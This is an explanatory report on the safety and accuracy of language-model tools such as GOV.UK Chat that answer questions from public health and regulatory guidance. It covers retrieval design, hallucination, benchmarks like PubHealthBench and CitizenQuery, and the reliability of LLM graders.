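# Safety and accountability of language-model tools that answer questions from public health and regulatory guidance

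## What the tools are and how they produce an answer

Governments, regulators and companies now use large language models to answer questions from official guidance, such as vaccination advice, outbreak instructions, drug-approval rules and tax rules. A large language model is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and can then write a fluent reply to almost any question. Without other sources, it answers from what it learned in training, which may be out of date or wrong. Most tools for official guidance therefore add a search system that looks for relevant passages in a *corpus*, the fixed collection of documents from which the tool may answer. The model then writes its reply from those passages. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

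A parent might ask such a tool how long a child with measles must stay off school. According to *Public health exclusion periods in children and young people's settings*, a British government table for schools and nurseries updated on 11 May 2026, the child must stay off until 4 days after the rash started. The tool goes through several steps to produce an answer, and an error at any step can change the number it gives.

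### What guidance is

Guidance is an agency's published explanation of what it recommends or how it interprets the rules, and it is usually not binding law. According to Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026) in *Healthier LLMs*, public health guidance differs from tools that help a doctor decide about one patient in that agencies write guidance for whole populations, often err on the side of caution, and revise it as evidence and policy change.

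For example, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) wants people with suspected measles to isolate, although it expects most suspected cases to turn out to be something else. Its advice depends on the state of the outbreak as well as on the patient. When measles is spreading widely in an area, local health teams stop following up every case and concentrate on the contacts and places at highest risk. UKHSA also revises its guidance often. Its *National measles guidelines* (2026) went through eight versions between October 2023 and July 2026, four of them in the twelve weeks from mid-January to early April 2024. Some revisions only tidied up references to withdrawn web pages, but others changed information on products and doses. In January 2026 MMRV, a vaccine that also covers chickenpox, replaced MMR in the routine childhood schedule, so a model trained on older text would name the wrong routine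 vaccine for a one-year-old.

A tool can also misstate guidance by changing its wording. Under these guidelines, head teachers "may wish to consider" excluding unvaccinated children who have been exposed to the virus. If a tool changes this to "must exclude", it turns an option into a requirement, even if every number in its answer is correct.

The 4-day answer also leaves out some of the official advice. UKHSA specifies 4 full days after the rash appears, advises returning only after full recovery because other infections often follow measles, and wants unvaccinated siblings to stay away for the incubation period, which can be 7 to 21 days. A government page for health workers, *MMR catchup programme*, gives the time away from school as 5 days from the onset of rash in one section and 4 days after it in another. These may well be the same period, counted with and without the day the rash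 appeared, but a parent who sees only one number cannot know that.

### Four kinds of tool

Some chatbots, such as the British government's GOV.UK Chat and the US site America.gov, answer questions from the public. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) presented a similar prototype, FDA Insights, on a 2024 poster. It drew on the agency's food pages, recall data and some of its veterinary guidance. When the developers asked it who had won the American football championship, it replied that its documents did not cover that.

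Some assistants are built for agency staff, such as the FDA's internal tool Elsa. The US health department (HHS) lists a narrower one, the *OPPQ Policy Bot (AKA Policy and Guidance Documents Search)*, in its inventory of AI systems. The FDA began work on it in September 2024. Staff type a query, and the bot returns links to the published guidance and policy documents that apply. The department classed it as affecting neither rights nor safety, a classification that is easier to defend for a tool that points to documents than for one that tells people what to do.

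Companies use compliance tools to work out what regulators expect of them. Kim and Min (2024), in *From RAG to QA-RAG*, built an early one for drug makers on 1,404 guideline documents, most of them from the FDA and the rest from an international body that harmonises drug rules. Their system searches once with the question and once with a draft answer, written by a model they had trained on the FDA's published questions and answers. The draft need not be correct, as long as its wording resembles the passage that would answer the question. A bad draft can still bring in the wrong documents, and the system then re-scores everything it found against the original question. A later assistant, which Yang, Bian and Tang (2026) developed with the drug company Roche in *RegGuard*, covers internal procedures and quality records as well as outside regulation.

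People also ask general chatbots these questions, but those chatbots are not limited to a fixed set of documents. They may answer from training alone or from the open web, where old copies of guidance remain. For instance, the website of Thursby school in Cumbria has an earlier version of the exclusion table, which words the chickenpox entry differently from the current version and lists rubella as "German measles".

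### Preparing the documents

The developers first choose the corpus, the set of documents the tool can search. *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record issued by the UK's technology department (DSIT) in October 2025, states that GOV.UK Chat's corpus includes about 100,000 of the site's more than 700,000 pages. A filter removes whole types of document that are likely to contain personal data or are poorly suited to a chatbot. The publishing system sends each new or updated page to the search index, so the tool keeps up with revisions. If the filter removes the page needed to answer a question, or an outdated page stays in the index, no later step can correct the problem.

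Text can also be lost when documents are loaded. At Roche, 140 of 454 PDF files at first yielded no usable text, many of them presumably scans. Yang and colleagues then ran software that recognises printed characters, which reduced the failures to five. Without that step, the search would have missed nearly a third of the PDFs, and users would have had no sign of it.

The developers next split each document into *chunks*, because search works better on short passages than on whole documents. The crude method is to cut after a fixed number of characters. Applied to the exclusion table, it could leave "Rubella" at the end of one chunk and "5 days after their rash started" at the start of the next, which would not show which disease the 5 days apply to. Legal text can be damaged in the same way. In *PolicyBot*, a paper on a question-answering system for policy documents, Nagarajan, Kumar and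 Santhiappan (2025) warn that an arbitrary cut can distort a clause or drop the context it depends on. For example, an exception in the next sentence may end up in another chunk.

A common remedy is to split documents at their headings and keep each heading attached to its text. Feldman and colleagues split 687 British public health documents into 5,358 chunks this way, and GOV.UK Chat splits its 100,000 pages into roughly 700,000. Yang and colleagues go further and join passages with similar meanings even when they are some distance apart, so a rule in the main text can be in the same chunk as its clarification in an appendix.

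Chunks can also be too long. The exclusion table covers more than 40 infections, so a chunk that holds all of it is not a close match for a question about any one of them. Feldman and colleagues found that once the right chunk ran past 700 to 800 words, the search still tended to find it but placed it much lower in the list. They did not cut the same text at different lengths, so some other feature of long passages may be part of the cause. Kim and Min used longer chunks of 10,000 characters, perhaps 1,600 words, with an overlap of 2,000 characters, to keep the overall view of each guideline.

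### Searching by words and by meaning

When the parent's question arrives, the system has to find the relevant chunks. Keyword search, the older method, ranks chunks by the terms they share with the question and gives rare terms more weight. Its mistakes come from wording. The official table refers to children staying away from "the setting", never from "school", so a parent's search for "off school" matches less of the right row than one might expect. In the old copy at Thursby, "measles" also matches the row for German measles, where the number is 5.

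Meaning-based search (also called dense or semantic search) can find relevant text even when its wording differs from the question's. An embedding model turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, several thousand in the larger models, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The same model converts the question, and the system ranks chunks by how closely their lists align with the question's. This method can confuse passages that are nearly identical. The rows for measles and rubella, for example, differ by little more than the name of the disease and a single digit, so the model gives them similar lists.

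Feldman and colleagues measured both methods on 7,929 questions, each of which had one correct chunk. The best embedding model put that chunk first for 76% of questions and among the first ten for 98%. For BM25, a standard keyword method, the figures were 65% and 91%. Embedding models varied widely, and one small model put the correct chunk first for only 27% of questions, far fewer than BM25. The keyword results probably overstate how well the method would work on parents' questions, because a language model wrote the test questions from the chunks themselves and likely reused some of their vocabulary, which parents do not do.

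### Merging the two rankings

Since the two methods fail in different ways, many systems run both and merge the results. Feldman and colleagues used a weighted form of reciprocal rank fusion, which gives every chunk a score R:

R = a/(60 + dense rank) + (1 − a)/(60 + keyword rank)

The dense rank is the chunk's place in the meaning-based list, and the keyword rank is its place in the keyword list. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the meaning-based list counts. The constant 60 comes from earlier work on the method and reduces the advantage of first place over second in each list from twice the score to less than 2% more.

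Suppose a = 0.75, the value that worked best for the strongest embedding model, and the measles row of the official table comes first by meaning but only tenth by keywords, because of the "school" problem. It scores 0.75/61 + 0.25/70 = 0.015867. If the passage with "5 days" from the page for health workers, which does mention school, comes third in both lists, it scores 0.75/63 + 0.25/63 = 0.015873 and ranks higher. The formula uses only positions, so the measles row would get the same score even if it were a far better match than anything else in the meaning-based list. Small changes would reverse the order. The measles row would score 0.015918 and rank higher if it came ninth by keywords, and it would also rank higher from tenth place if a were 0.80.

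Every embedding model in the study did better on average with merging than alone. The strongest model ranked the right chunk first for 80% of questions, up from 76%, and the small model that had managed 27% rose to 63%. But the best weight varied from 0.50 to 0.80 depending on the model, so a developer has to tune it on real guidance, and again after changing the model. GOV.UK Chat has so far used a different method. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a search by meaning, followed by an adjustment that favours more current and more relevant types of document, though the team had tried merged search in experiments.

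Some systems add a second, slower ranking step using a re-ranker. It reads the question and one chunk together, whereas an embedding model processes them separately, so it has a better chance of noticing that a rule applies only under some condition. Yang and colleagues trained one on about 4,300 pairs of questions and passages from Roche's files. With fifteen passages per question, they report that the correct file was among the results 60% of the time under plain cutting, 74% with their own method of cutting and 80% when they added the re-ranker to their method. However, the reported share under plain cutting falls from 69% with three passages to 60% with fifteen, which the paper's own definition rules out because a longer list cannot contain the right file less often than a shorter one. An improvement is plausible, but this inconsistency makes its size harder to trust.

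### Writing the answer

The system now pastes the highest-ranked chunks into a prompt with the question and some instructions, and the language model writes an answer. GOV.UK Chat's instructions tell the model to rely on GOV.UK content and ignore its earlier training, but the model can fail to follow them. Nagarajan and colleagues gave each of six small models the same strict instructions, including one to reply "not enough context" when the passages did not suffice, and found that some still wrote longer answers with unsupported statements.

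Such additions are examples of hallucination, the best-known failure of language models, in which the model invents content, including sources that do not exist, and presents it as fact. Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) applies the word to any incorrect information that a system presents as fact, while Yang and colleagues also count content that the source does not support, even if it is true. The distinction matters for the parent. If the tool answers "5 days" because it retrieved the page for health workers, the model has copied a passage correctly without inventing anything, and the error is in the search or in the guidance.

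When writing answers, models add material from outside the relevant guidance more often than they omit key points. Feldman and colleagues gave eleven models up to fifteen chunks each and had another model grade their free-form answers. The medium and large models included the key points in roughly 88% to 97% of answers, but even the best of the eleven kept entirely to the relevant guidance in only 64%. The extra material often came from other chunks in the prompt. For example, a model asked about measles might add advice on chickenpox. This happened more often when the right chunk was lower in the list, so ranking it just below another chunk can matter even when the model receives both. The 64% figure is less concerning than it appears because the grader compared each answer with a single chunk, so it also marked down additions that other guidance supports. In addition, all eleven were open-weight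 models of modest size, well behind the strongest systems of 2026.

Retrieval is still worthwhile. On the multiple-choice version of the same questions, ten of the eleven models scored above 95% with retrieved passages, while GPT-4.5, a much larger model, scored 92.5% without them.

### Links and filters

Most of these tools attach links to their sources. How precise a link can be depends on how the tool splits documents into chunks. *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval* (2025), an engineering note from the GOV.UK Chat team, gives this as a reason for the team to keep its own chunks, since each one matches a section of a page and the answer can link to that section. Nagarajan and colleagues instead show the user the exact chunks that went into the prompt. Either way, the reader may be shown a passage that the model received but did not use, or one that does not support the sentence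 they are reading. Models also make up web addresses. Government Digital Service says that giving the GOV.UK Chat model content in a structured format, along with other changes to the prompt, helped to avoid this.

Filters check both the question and the answer. GOV.UK Chat rejects any question containing something that looks like an email address, phone number or card number, so a parent who pastes in a school's contact details gets no answer until they remove them. A language model then sorts the remaining questions into greetings, requests for advice and questions to be answered from the guidance, and the tool handles each type differently. If the model mislabels a question that the guidance could answer, the tool can handle it the wrong way.

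Before the tool sends its answer, a language model checks the draft in a second pass. DSIT says this check looks for advice that the tool should not give, and for language, tone or quality outside the accepted range. It is unlikely to catch the "5 days" error if the answer is polite and well written. Comparing the draft with the retrieved passages would not catch the error either, if those passages came from the page for health workers. The parent would then have to catch it, and the app reminds them to check the answer against the linked pages.

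## What makes an answer accurate, and how accuracy is tested

A parent who compares a tool's answer with the linked page is checking that the answer gives the right number or action, contains nothing false, adds nothing the guidance does not support, and leaves out nothing the parent needs. People use "accurate" for any of these four properties, and an answer can have three of them and lack the fourth.

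### Four properties

After a scabies outbreak in a care home, for example, UKHSA advises staff to keep checking residents and each other for new symptoms once everyone has finished treatment. The checks should continue for 12 weeks, or two incubation cycles of the mite, from the day symptoms began in the last known case. Suppose a manager asks how long the home should keep up these checks.

| Answer | Property it lacks | Why |
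| --- | --- | --- |
| "4 weeks." | Picks the right option | The period is 12 weeks. |
| "12 weeks from the start of symptoms in the last known case, which is one incubation cycle of the mite." | States nothing false | 12 weeks is two cycles. |
| "12 weeks from the start of symptoms in the last known case. Residents should not share towels during that time." | Adds nothing unsupported | The passage has nothing on towels, though the advice may be sound. |
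| "12 weeks." | Leaves out nothing needed | A manager who counts from the first case will stop too early. |

On a multiple-choice test, the false "4 weeks" answer would be marked wrong, but the answer with the wrong number of incubation cycles would get full marks because it names the right period.

The answer "4 weeks" is also real. In *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's model o1 gave it in response to a question about this passage.

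Feldman and colleagues turned three of these properties into marking criteria. Faithfulness means the answer contains no claim, advice or information absent from the guidance supplied to the grader. Completeness means it includes every key point needed to answer the question fully. Factual consistency means the parts of the answer that relate to the guidance are correct and keep its intended meaning. A false sentence about towels would therefore count against faithfulness but not factual consistency, since the passage does not cover towels. A faithful answer can still be untrue if the guidance it repeats is out of date.

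### How PubHealthBench works

Harris and colleagues at UKHSA built PubHealthBench to find out how well language models know British public health guidance. In a blog post, Harris gives three reasons to expect models to do badly. Guidance changes often, other countries publish slightly different advice on the same topics, and some guidance covers rare events, such as a spill of a particular chemical, that few other texts discuss. About 31% of the questions come from documents that the government at least partly updated in 2024, after many models' training data ended.

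The team collected 1,150 documents from GOV.UK and split them at their headings into 20,488 chunks. A language model picked out the chunks that contained a public health recommendation, and the team dropped any longer than about 2,000 words, which left 7,946. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, then wrote two questions about each chunk, each with one correct answer and six plausible wrong ones. Another Llama model checked the resulting 15,666 questions and flagged about 1,200 as possibly faulty. The team removed those, along with questions on withdrawn guidance, and set aside about 4,000 others to balance web pages and PDFs. The published benchmark has 8,090 questions from 687 documents, and 7,929 of these questions make up the test set.

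Because a model wrote the questions, staff reviewed a random sample of 800 and judged about 5.5% to be ambiguous or invalid. In most of these, one of the "wrong" options was as good as the official answer, so a well-informed model would still choose the official answer about half the time. The highest score one could expect is therefore about 97%, which is 94.5% from the valid questions plus half of the remaining 5.5%.

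Some of the remaining questions are slightly imprecise. The scabies question asks how long the extra checks should last after everyone has finished treatment, but UKHSA counts the 12 weeks from the start of symptoms. Someone could choose "12 weeks", be marked correct and still count from the wrong day.

For a human comparison, five UKHSA employees who were not trained public health specialists split 600 of the questions. They could use search engines but no AI tools, and the instructions suggested spending no more than two minutes on each question. They got 88% right. This is a reasonable estimate of how a member of the public would do with a quick search, but not of how an expert, or a careful reader with the right document open, would do. With only five people, the score could easily have been a few points higher or lower.

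### Choosing an answer and writing one

The models had no search engine or documents, so the test measured what they had learned in training. GPT-4.5, then one of OpenAI's largest models, scored 92.5% on the multiple-choice test set. It did better on guidance written for the public (96%) than on guidance for clinicians (91.5%), as did most of the other models. This is reassuring for public chatbots, since the public is least able to spot a mistake.

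The multiple-choice score counts a refusal as a wrong answer. On a reviewed subset of 760 questions, GPT-4o scored 92% on the questions it answered and 81% overall. A model that guesses every time therefore has an advantage over one that sometimes declines, which is a poor incentive for a tool that gives health advice.

Harris and colleagues then put the same 760 questions to the models without the options. Every model did much worse.

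| Model | Multiple choice | Free-form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 92% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 71% |
| o3-mini | 88% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5 | 93% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 19% |

No model reached 75% when it had to write its own answers, and the ranking changed. GPT-4.5 had the best multiple-choice score but was 15 points behind o1 on free-form answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was only 12 points behind GPT-4.5 on multiple choice but 40 points behind on free-form answers. An agency that picked a model by its multiple-choice score could easily pick one that writes less accurate answers than another available model.

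Models score lower on written answers partly because multiple-choice options can remind a model of the right answer, and it can often rule out the bad ones without knowing the guidance. Feldman and colleagues cite an experiment in which models did better than chance even when they saw only the options and not the question. A model can also add something wrong when it writes its own answer.

The marking was also stricter. GPT-4o-mini graded each answer pass or fail, using the official answer, the source chunk and five related chunks. To pass, an answer had to match the official one without omitting key details, and any extra detail had to appear in the chunks. The free-form score therefore combines all four properties, and a fail could mean a dangerous error or a missing qualification.

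Harris and colleagues had another model sort the failures by type. The main problems were omissions and contradictions of the guidance, rather than additions to it. They also read some of o1's contradictions themselves and found that many concerned timing. For example, o1 advised that people who had received the MenC meningitis vaccine at age 10 or over should ordinarily wait at least 12 months for the MenACWY vaccine, which covers more strains, but UKHSA allows any interval. In another answer, o1 advised stopping the flu drug zanamivir if doctors suspected resistance to it, whereas UKHSA advises continuing it and arranging urgent tests.

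### Newer models

The leading companies have released several generations of models since these. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, tested a newer group on the multiple-choice questions, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average score was 83%, the highest for any of the automatically scored medical tests in their collection. That is below GPT-4.5's score because the group also included many small models, some with a few billion parameters. The average shows that the test is now fairly easy, but not how well the best models do on it.

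Other medical benchmarks have the same problem. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that the leading models now score so close to the maximum on MedQA and PubMedQA, two standard question sets, that the results no longer separate them. When scores are that high, part of the remaining gap comes from mistakes in the test itself. The same paper describes an audit that found more than twenty errors in the calculators used to produce the official answers for MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations.

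Warner and colleagues did not run the free-form version of PubHealthBench, whose results would be more useful. The closest recent evidence comes from another field. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports results for 615 business questions under two marking schemes. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, scored 88.0% under the standard scheme but only 50.9% when an answer had to be complete to count. GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model, scored 63.9% and 13.2%. The newer model gave complete answers much more often, but a high standard score can still go with many incomplete answers. This is probably partly because a complete answer has to include every required point. If an answer needs five points and a model includes each one 88% of the time, independently of the others, it will include all five only 53% of the time.

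Business questions may well need more points per answer than questions about guidance, so the gap could be smaller for a tool like GOV.UK Chat. I still expect the best models of late 2026 to beat o1's 74% on PubHealthBench by a good margin, and to score lower on free-form answers than on multiple choice.

### Adding retrieval

Most official tools do not rely on a model's memory, so Feldman and colleagues gave eleven models passages retrieved from the same guidance and reran both versions of the test. Multiple-choice scores rose substantially. Llama 3.1 8B went from 80% to 98%, and several models came close to 99%. Only the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, stayed low, at 66%.

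The best score was 99.5%, above the 97% that Harris and colleagues had estimated as the maximum. This is probably because each question came from a single passage. When two options are equally good in general, a model given the passage can identify the intended answer. If so, the last few points measure how well a model matches options to a text, and a member of the public needs more than that from a tool. The top-scoring model, Llama 3.3 70B, also wrote the questions.

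Retrieval improved free-form answers less evenly. As the previous section described, the medium and large models included the key points in about 88% to 97% of their answers, but even the best model stayed within the relevant guidance in only 64%. The main fault with retrieval was added material, whereas models answering from memory had mostly omitted or contradicted parts of the guidance. This makes sense because a model with fifteen passages in its prompt is less likely to omit a point and has much more text from which to add extra material.

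However, part of the change comes from the grading. The original study gave the grader six chunks and accepted extra details found in any of them. The follow-up gave it only one, so an extra detail that passed in 2025 could fail in 2026. The two sets of free-form scores are therefore not comparable, and the difference between them does not show that retrieval makes models less faithful.

Feldman and colleagues grouped the answers by whether the search had ranked the right chunk first, second to fourth, fifth to seventh, or eighth to fifteenth. Faithfulness fell sharply as the chunk moved down the list, but completeness fell only slightly, even when the chunk ranked fifth or lower.

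The researchers did not test the same passages in different orders, so it is uncertain whether position alone causes the fall in faithfulness. A chunk usually ranks low because many others resemble it, and those near-copies would make a model more likely to add material wherever the right chunk appeared. A test that changed only the right chunk's position would show whether position is the cause.

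Passing more chunks to the model makes it more likely to receive the right one, but also adds more material that the answer does not need. On multiple-choice questions, most of the models tested did best with three to five chunks.

### When a model does the marking

Experts cannot read tens of thousands of written answers, so researchers usually have another language model grade them. The free-form scores above are only as reliable as that model's grading. Feldman and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. To test it, they had two human experts grade the same 100 answers and compared the results using Cohen's kappa.

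Kappa measures how much two markers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the markers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each passes an answer. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

When two experts checked 150 early questions for PubHealthBench, they agreed on 81% of them, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.39. Those figures imply about 69% agreement by chance, since (0.81 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69) is about 0.39. Most of the questions were fine, so two people who approved nearly all of them without reading them would also have agreed most of the time.

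These are the kappas for the free-form answers:

| Criterion | Between the two experts | Grader and expert 1 | Grader and expert 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Completeness | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Factual consistency | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The grader agreed with each expert on faithfulness about as well as the experts agreed with each other. It did somewhat worse on completeness, but still reasonably well. These figures are rough because they come from only 100 answers (the 0.64 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.78), but they are good enough to compare one system with another.

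The grader's agreement with the experts on factual consistency was close to chance. This could be partly because very few answers contained a factual error, in which case a handful of disagreements would push kappa towards zero. But the two experts reached a kappa of 0.46 on the same answers, so there were errors to detect, and the grader mostly missed them. Feldman and colleagues therefore base their conclusions on faithfulness and completeness and treat the factual scores as indicative only. This leaves the study without a reliable figure for how often a tool with retrieval misstates the guidance, which is probably what a health agency would most want to know.

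In the original study, Harris and colleagues tested their grader, GPT-4o-mini, on known right and wrong options rewritten as chatbot-style sentences, and it sorted more than 99% of about 10,500 examples correctly. Marking real answers is harder, because a real answer may have one wrong clause in an otherwise correct paragraph, while a wrong option is usually wrong throughout. They also repeated the free-form marking with three other models as graders, and the four agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.64 on a version of the measure for more than two graders. This agreement makes it less likely that the results depend on one unusual grader, though all four could still miss the same errors.

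Grades also depend on the instructions given to graders. For a set of medical exam questions, Warner and colleagues told their graders to decide separately whether an answer had the right core claim, matched the necessary details, made a substantive addition or contained a critical error. These criteria are close to the four properties above, but the rule on additions is looser. It allows brief context and standard supporting detail, while the rule Feldman and colleagues used counts any new information against an answer. The same answers could therefore be graded as much more faithful under one rule than under the other.

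*RepQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) marked free-form answers another way, without asking a model to judge them. It gave each answer to a second model, which had to use it to pick the right option in a multiple-choice question. If the second model chose correctly, the answer probably contained the key information. At first the second model often ignored the answer and relied on what it had learned in training, so the researchers rewrote the questions until it needed the answer's text to choose correctly. This method is good at detecting a missing point but would usually miss a false or unsupported addition. For example, the towel sentence would not stop the second model from choosing "12 weeks".

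Qiu and colleagues used this method to study plain language, which matters for any tool meant for the public. Training models to write more simply made their answers easier to read but often less accurate, because the models left out things the reader needed. Shortening the scabies answer to "12 weeks" loses accuracy in the same way.

### What these tests leave out

Every question in PubHealthBench has an answer in the guidance, so the benchmark cannot test whether a tool can detect when its documents do not cover a question. The questions are also unusually well formed, because the instructions for writing them required each one to include the disease, the group of people and any other context needed for an answer. A parent is more likely to ask "how long is she off for?", and a tool that does well on the benchmark may still do badly on questions that leave out this context.

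Each question also comes from a single chunk, and marking answers against that chunk alone can make a tool look worse than it is, as the previous section explained. Some of the 36% of the best model's answers that failed on faithfulness probably failed only because they added information that other guidance supports, but the study by Feldman and colleagues cannot show how many.

Marking an answer against a single passage can make a tool look better than it is. For example, "4 days after the rash started" is a complete answer when marked against the measles row of the exclusion table, but it omits the advice on unvaccinated siblings, which is in a different document.

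## How accurate government chatbots are in use

People ask government chatbots vaguer questions than the ones in PubHealthBench, and some stop reading after the first line of the reply. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot gives the public correct answers. The evidence on GOV.UK Chat is better because the British government has tested it with real users since 2023 and published some results, and outsiders have tested it since its release.

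### From the first pilot to the app

The Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, tested a prototype chatbot inside government, then with a dozen users, and then invited 1,000 people to try it in late 2023. Its *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that nearly 70% of users found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied, based on 157 survey responses. Experts who marked a sample of answers found that accuracy fell short of the standard required for GOV.UK. The team also saw a few hallucinations, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name, so people may be more likely to believe mistakes from an official chatbot than from an unknown one.

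The next pilot began in November 2024 on selected business pages. Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reported that specialists at HMRC, the UK tax authority, were scoring answers, and acknowledged that nobody in the industry had reached 100% accuracy. A pilot in the GOV.UK app followed in October 2025. The tool went live in the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity, and the government announced it on 14 May.

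| Stage | Users | Questions | Model writing the answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invited pilot, late 2023 | 1,000 invited | Not published | GPT-3.5 |
| Business pages, from November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini |
| App pilot, October 2025 | 641 | 2,670 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Unadvertised release, March to May 2026 | Over 7,800 | Over 15,000 | A Claude model |

### What the 90% measures

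GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in the team's earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The team does not date the 76% figure or say whether both figures come from the same questions, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from better search, better models or a different mix of questions.

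Government Digital Service judges the tool on six criteria:

- groundedness, or faithfulness to the GOV.UK content that the search retrieved
- relevance and answer rate: the answer addresses the question, and the tool handles out-of-scope questions correctly
- factual accuracy: every fact agrees with GOV.UK
- factual completeness: the answer includes all necessary details
- reliability: the tool performs consistently and gives consistent answers
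- reputational safety: the tool avoids inappropriate or inaccurate answers that would embarrass the government

The team does not break down the 90% figure by criterion. Subject experts, content designers and a language model all mark answers, and an automated monitor flags live conversations for people to review. DSIT says the model's marking relies partly on sample questions paired with an "ideal answer". These test sets are not public, according to DSIT, so nobody outside government can repeat the test.

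The 90% accuracy figure also depends on how much of the marking the model did. If GOV.UK Chat's grader misses factual errors as often as the one Feldman and colleagues used, the figure is too high. However, the marking rule can make it too low. Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of content published on GOV.UK, so an answer can fail without containing anything false.

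In the app pilot, the team reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions. If the 90% figure comes from that review, its margin of error is less than two percentage points either way, so sample size is a smaller concern. But the users were volunteers who had installed a test version of the app on an iPhone, and they may not ask the same questions as the wider public.

The team also reports that the tool answers 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% counts only questions that received an answer, then out of 100 in-scope questions, about 79 got an accurate answer, 9 got one that was not accurate enough and 12 got none. Accuracy should be read alongside the answer rate because a tool can raise its accuracy by declining difficult questions. After the web pilot, the developers let the tool ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, which should improve both accuracy and the answer rate.

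An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average. The developers put accuracy first and accepted the delay that came with more powerful models. They are considering showing the start of an answer while the model writes the rest, but this would mean redesigning some of the safety checks.

Users also made 508 attempts during the two pilots to trick the tool into an inappropriate or harmful reply, and the tool blocked them all. This is a good result, but the true success rate of such attempts could still be as high as about 0.6%, and the count can include only attempts that the team noticed. The result also does not measure how the tool handles honest but badly worded questions.

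User surveys are a poor substitute for marking the answers for accuracy. In the app pilot, 73% of respondents found the tool useful and 64% were satisfied, almost the same as in 2023, when the tool ran on a much weaker model. Only 45 people responded, so the survey could have missed a real change, but there is no sign that satisfaction rose with accuracy.

### What partial answers excuse

The team explains the tool's misses by saying that it often answers only part of a question. Some of this is deliberate, because when GOV.UK has no complete answer, the tool gives a partial one and points to the closest guidance, which is better than guessing the rest.

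A partial answer does more harm when the reader cannot tell that something is missing. Someone who asks about childcare and maternity pay, and hears only about childcare, can ask again, but a reader who has never heard of a condition will not know to ask about it. Which?, the British consumer organisation, asked the tool about tax on rental income. The tool correctly explained that the first £1,000 is tax-free and gave the reporting limits and the registration deadline, but it left out that a landlord must choose between the £1,000 allowance and deducting actual expenses. A landlord who read that answer could claim both without noticing the mistake.

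The developers also have not said what share of the misses were partial answers and what share contradicted the guidance, so the 10% could be mostly harmless gaps or could include many serious errors.

### How general chatbots do on the same kind of question

The Government Digital Service says that GOV.UK Chat scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but gives no figures for those assistants. The most detailed public evidence on general models comes from CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark from the Open Data Institute, a London research organisation, and its American partners. The benchmark did not include GOV.UK Chat.

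*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 22,066 questions with short expected answers, covering all 16 topic areas on the GOV.UK home page. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, wrote the questions and answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages, on behalf of invented people of different ages and incomes from different parts of the UK. The researchers modelled the style on posts from Reddit and similar forums, because questions written by models tend to be stiff and full of keywords.

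Eleven models were tested without a search system. Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B, Kimi K2, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B were given 7,355 questions. The OpenAI models GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 were given a sample of 500.

To score an answer, a small classifier first sets aside refusals. Llama 3.1 8B then splits the answer into separate claims and checks each one against the facts in the expected answer. If the expected answer has K facts, and the model makes N claims of which S have support, then:

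precision = S/N

recall = S/K, capped at 1

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the expected answer has 10 facts and the model makes 12 claims, 9 of them supported. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.90 and the score is 0.82.

| Model | Average score | Median score | Claims beyond the expected number | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 16.6 | 0.4% |
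| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 8.4 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 5.4 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 14.2 | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 8.5 | 0.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 5.7 | 1.4% |

Scores vary widely around the averages. GPT-5.2's median is 0.96 but its average is 0.81, so most of its answers matched the expected ones almost completely and a minority hardly matched at all. The Open Data Institute gives examples of bad answers from other models. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant is available in Scotland, which it is not, and Llama 3.1 8B claimed that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order.

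The models also almost never declined to answer, and their replies averaged 5 to 17 more claims than the expected answer, depending on the model. Majithia and colleagues describe the longest replies as full of tables and repeated or loosely related information.

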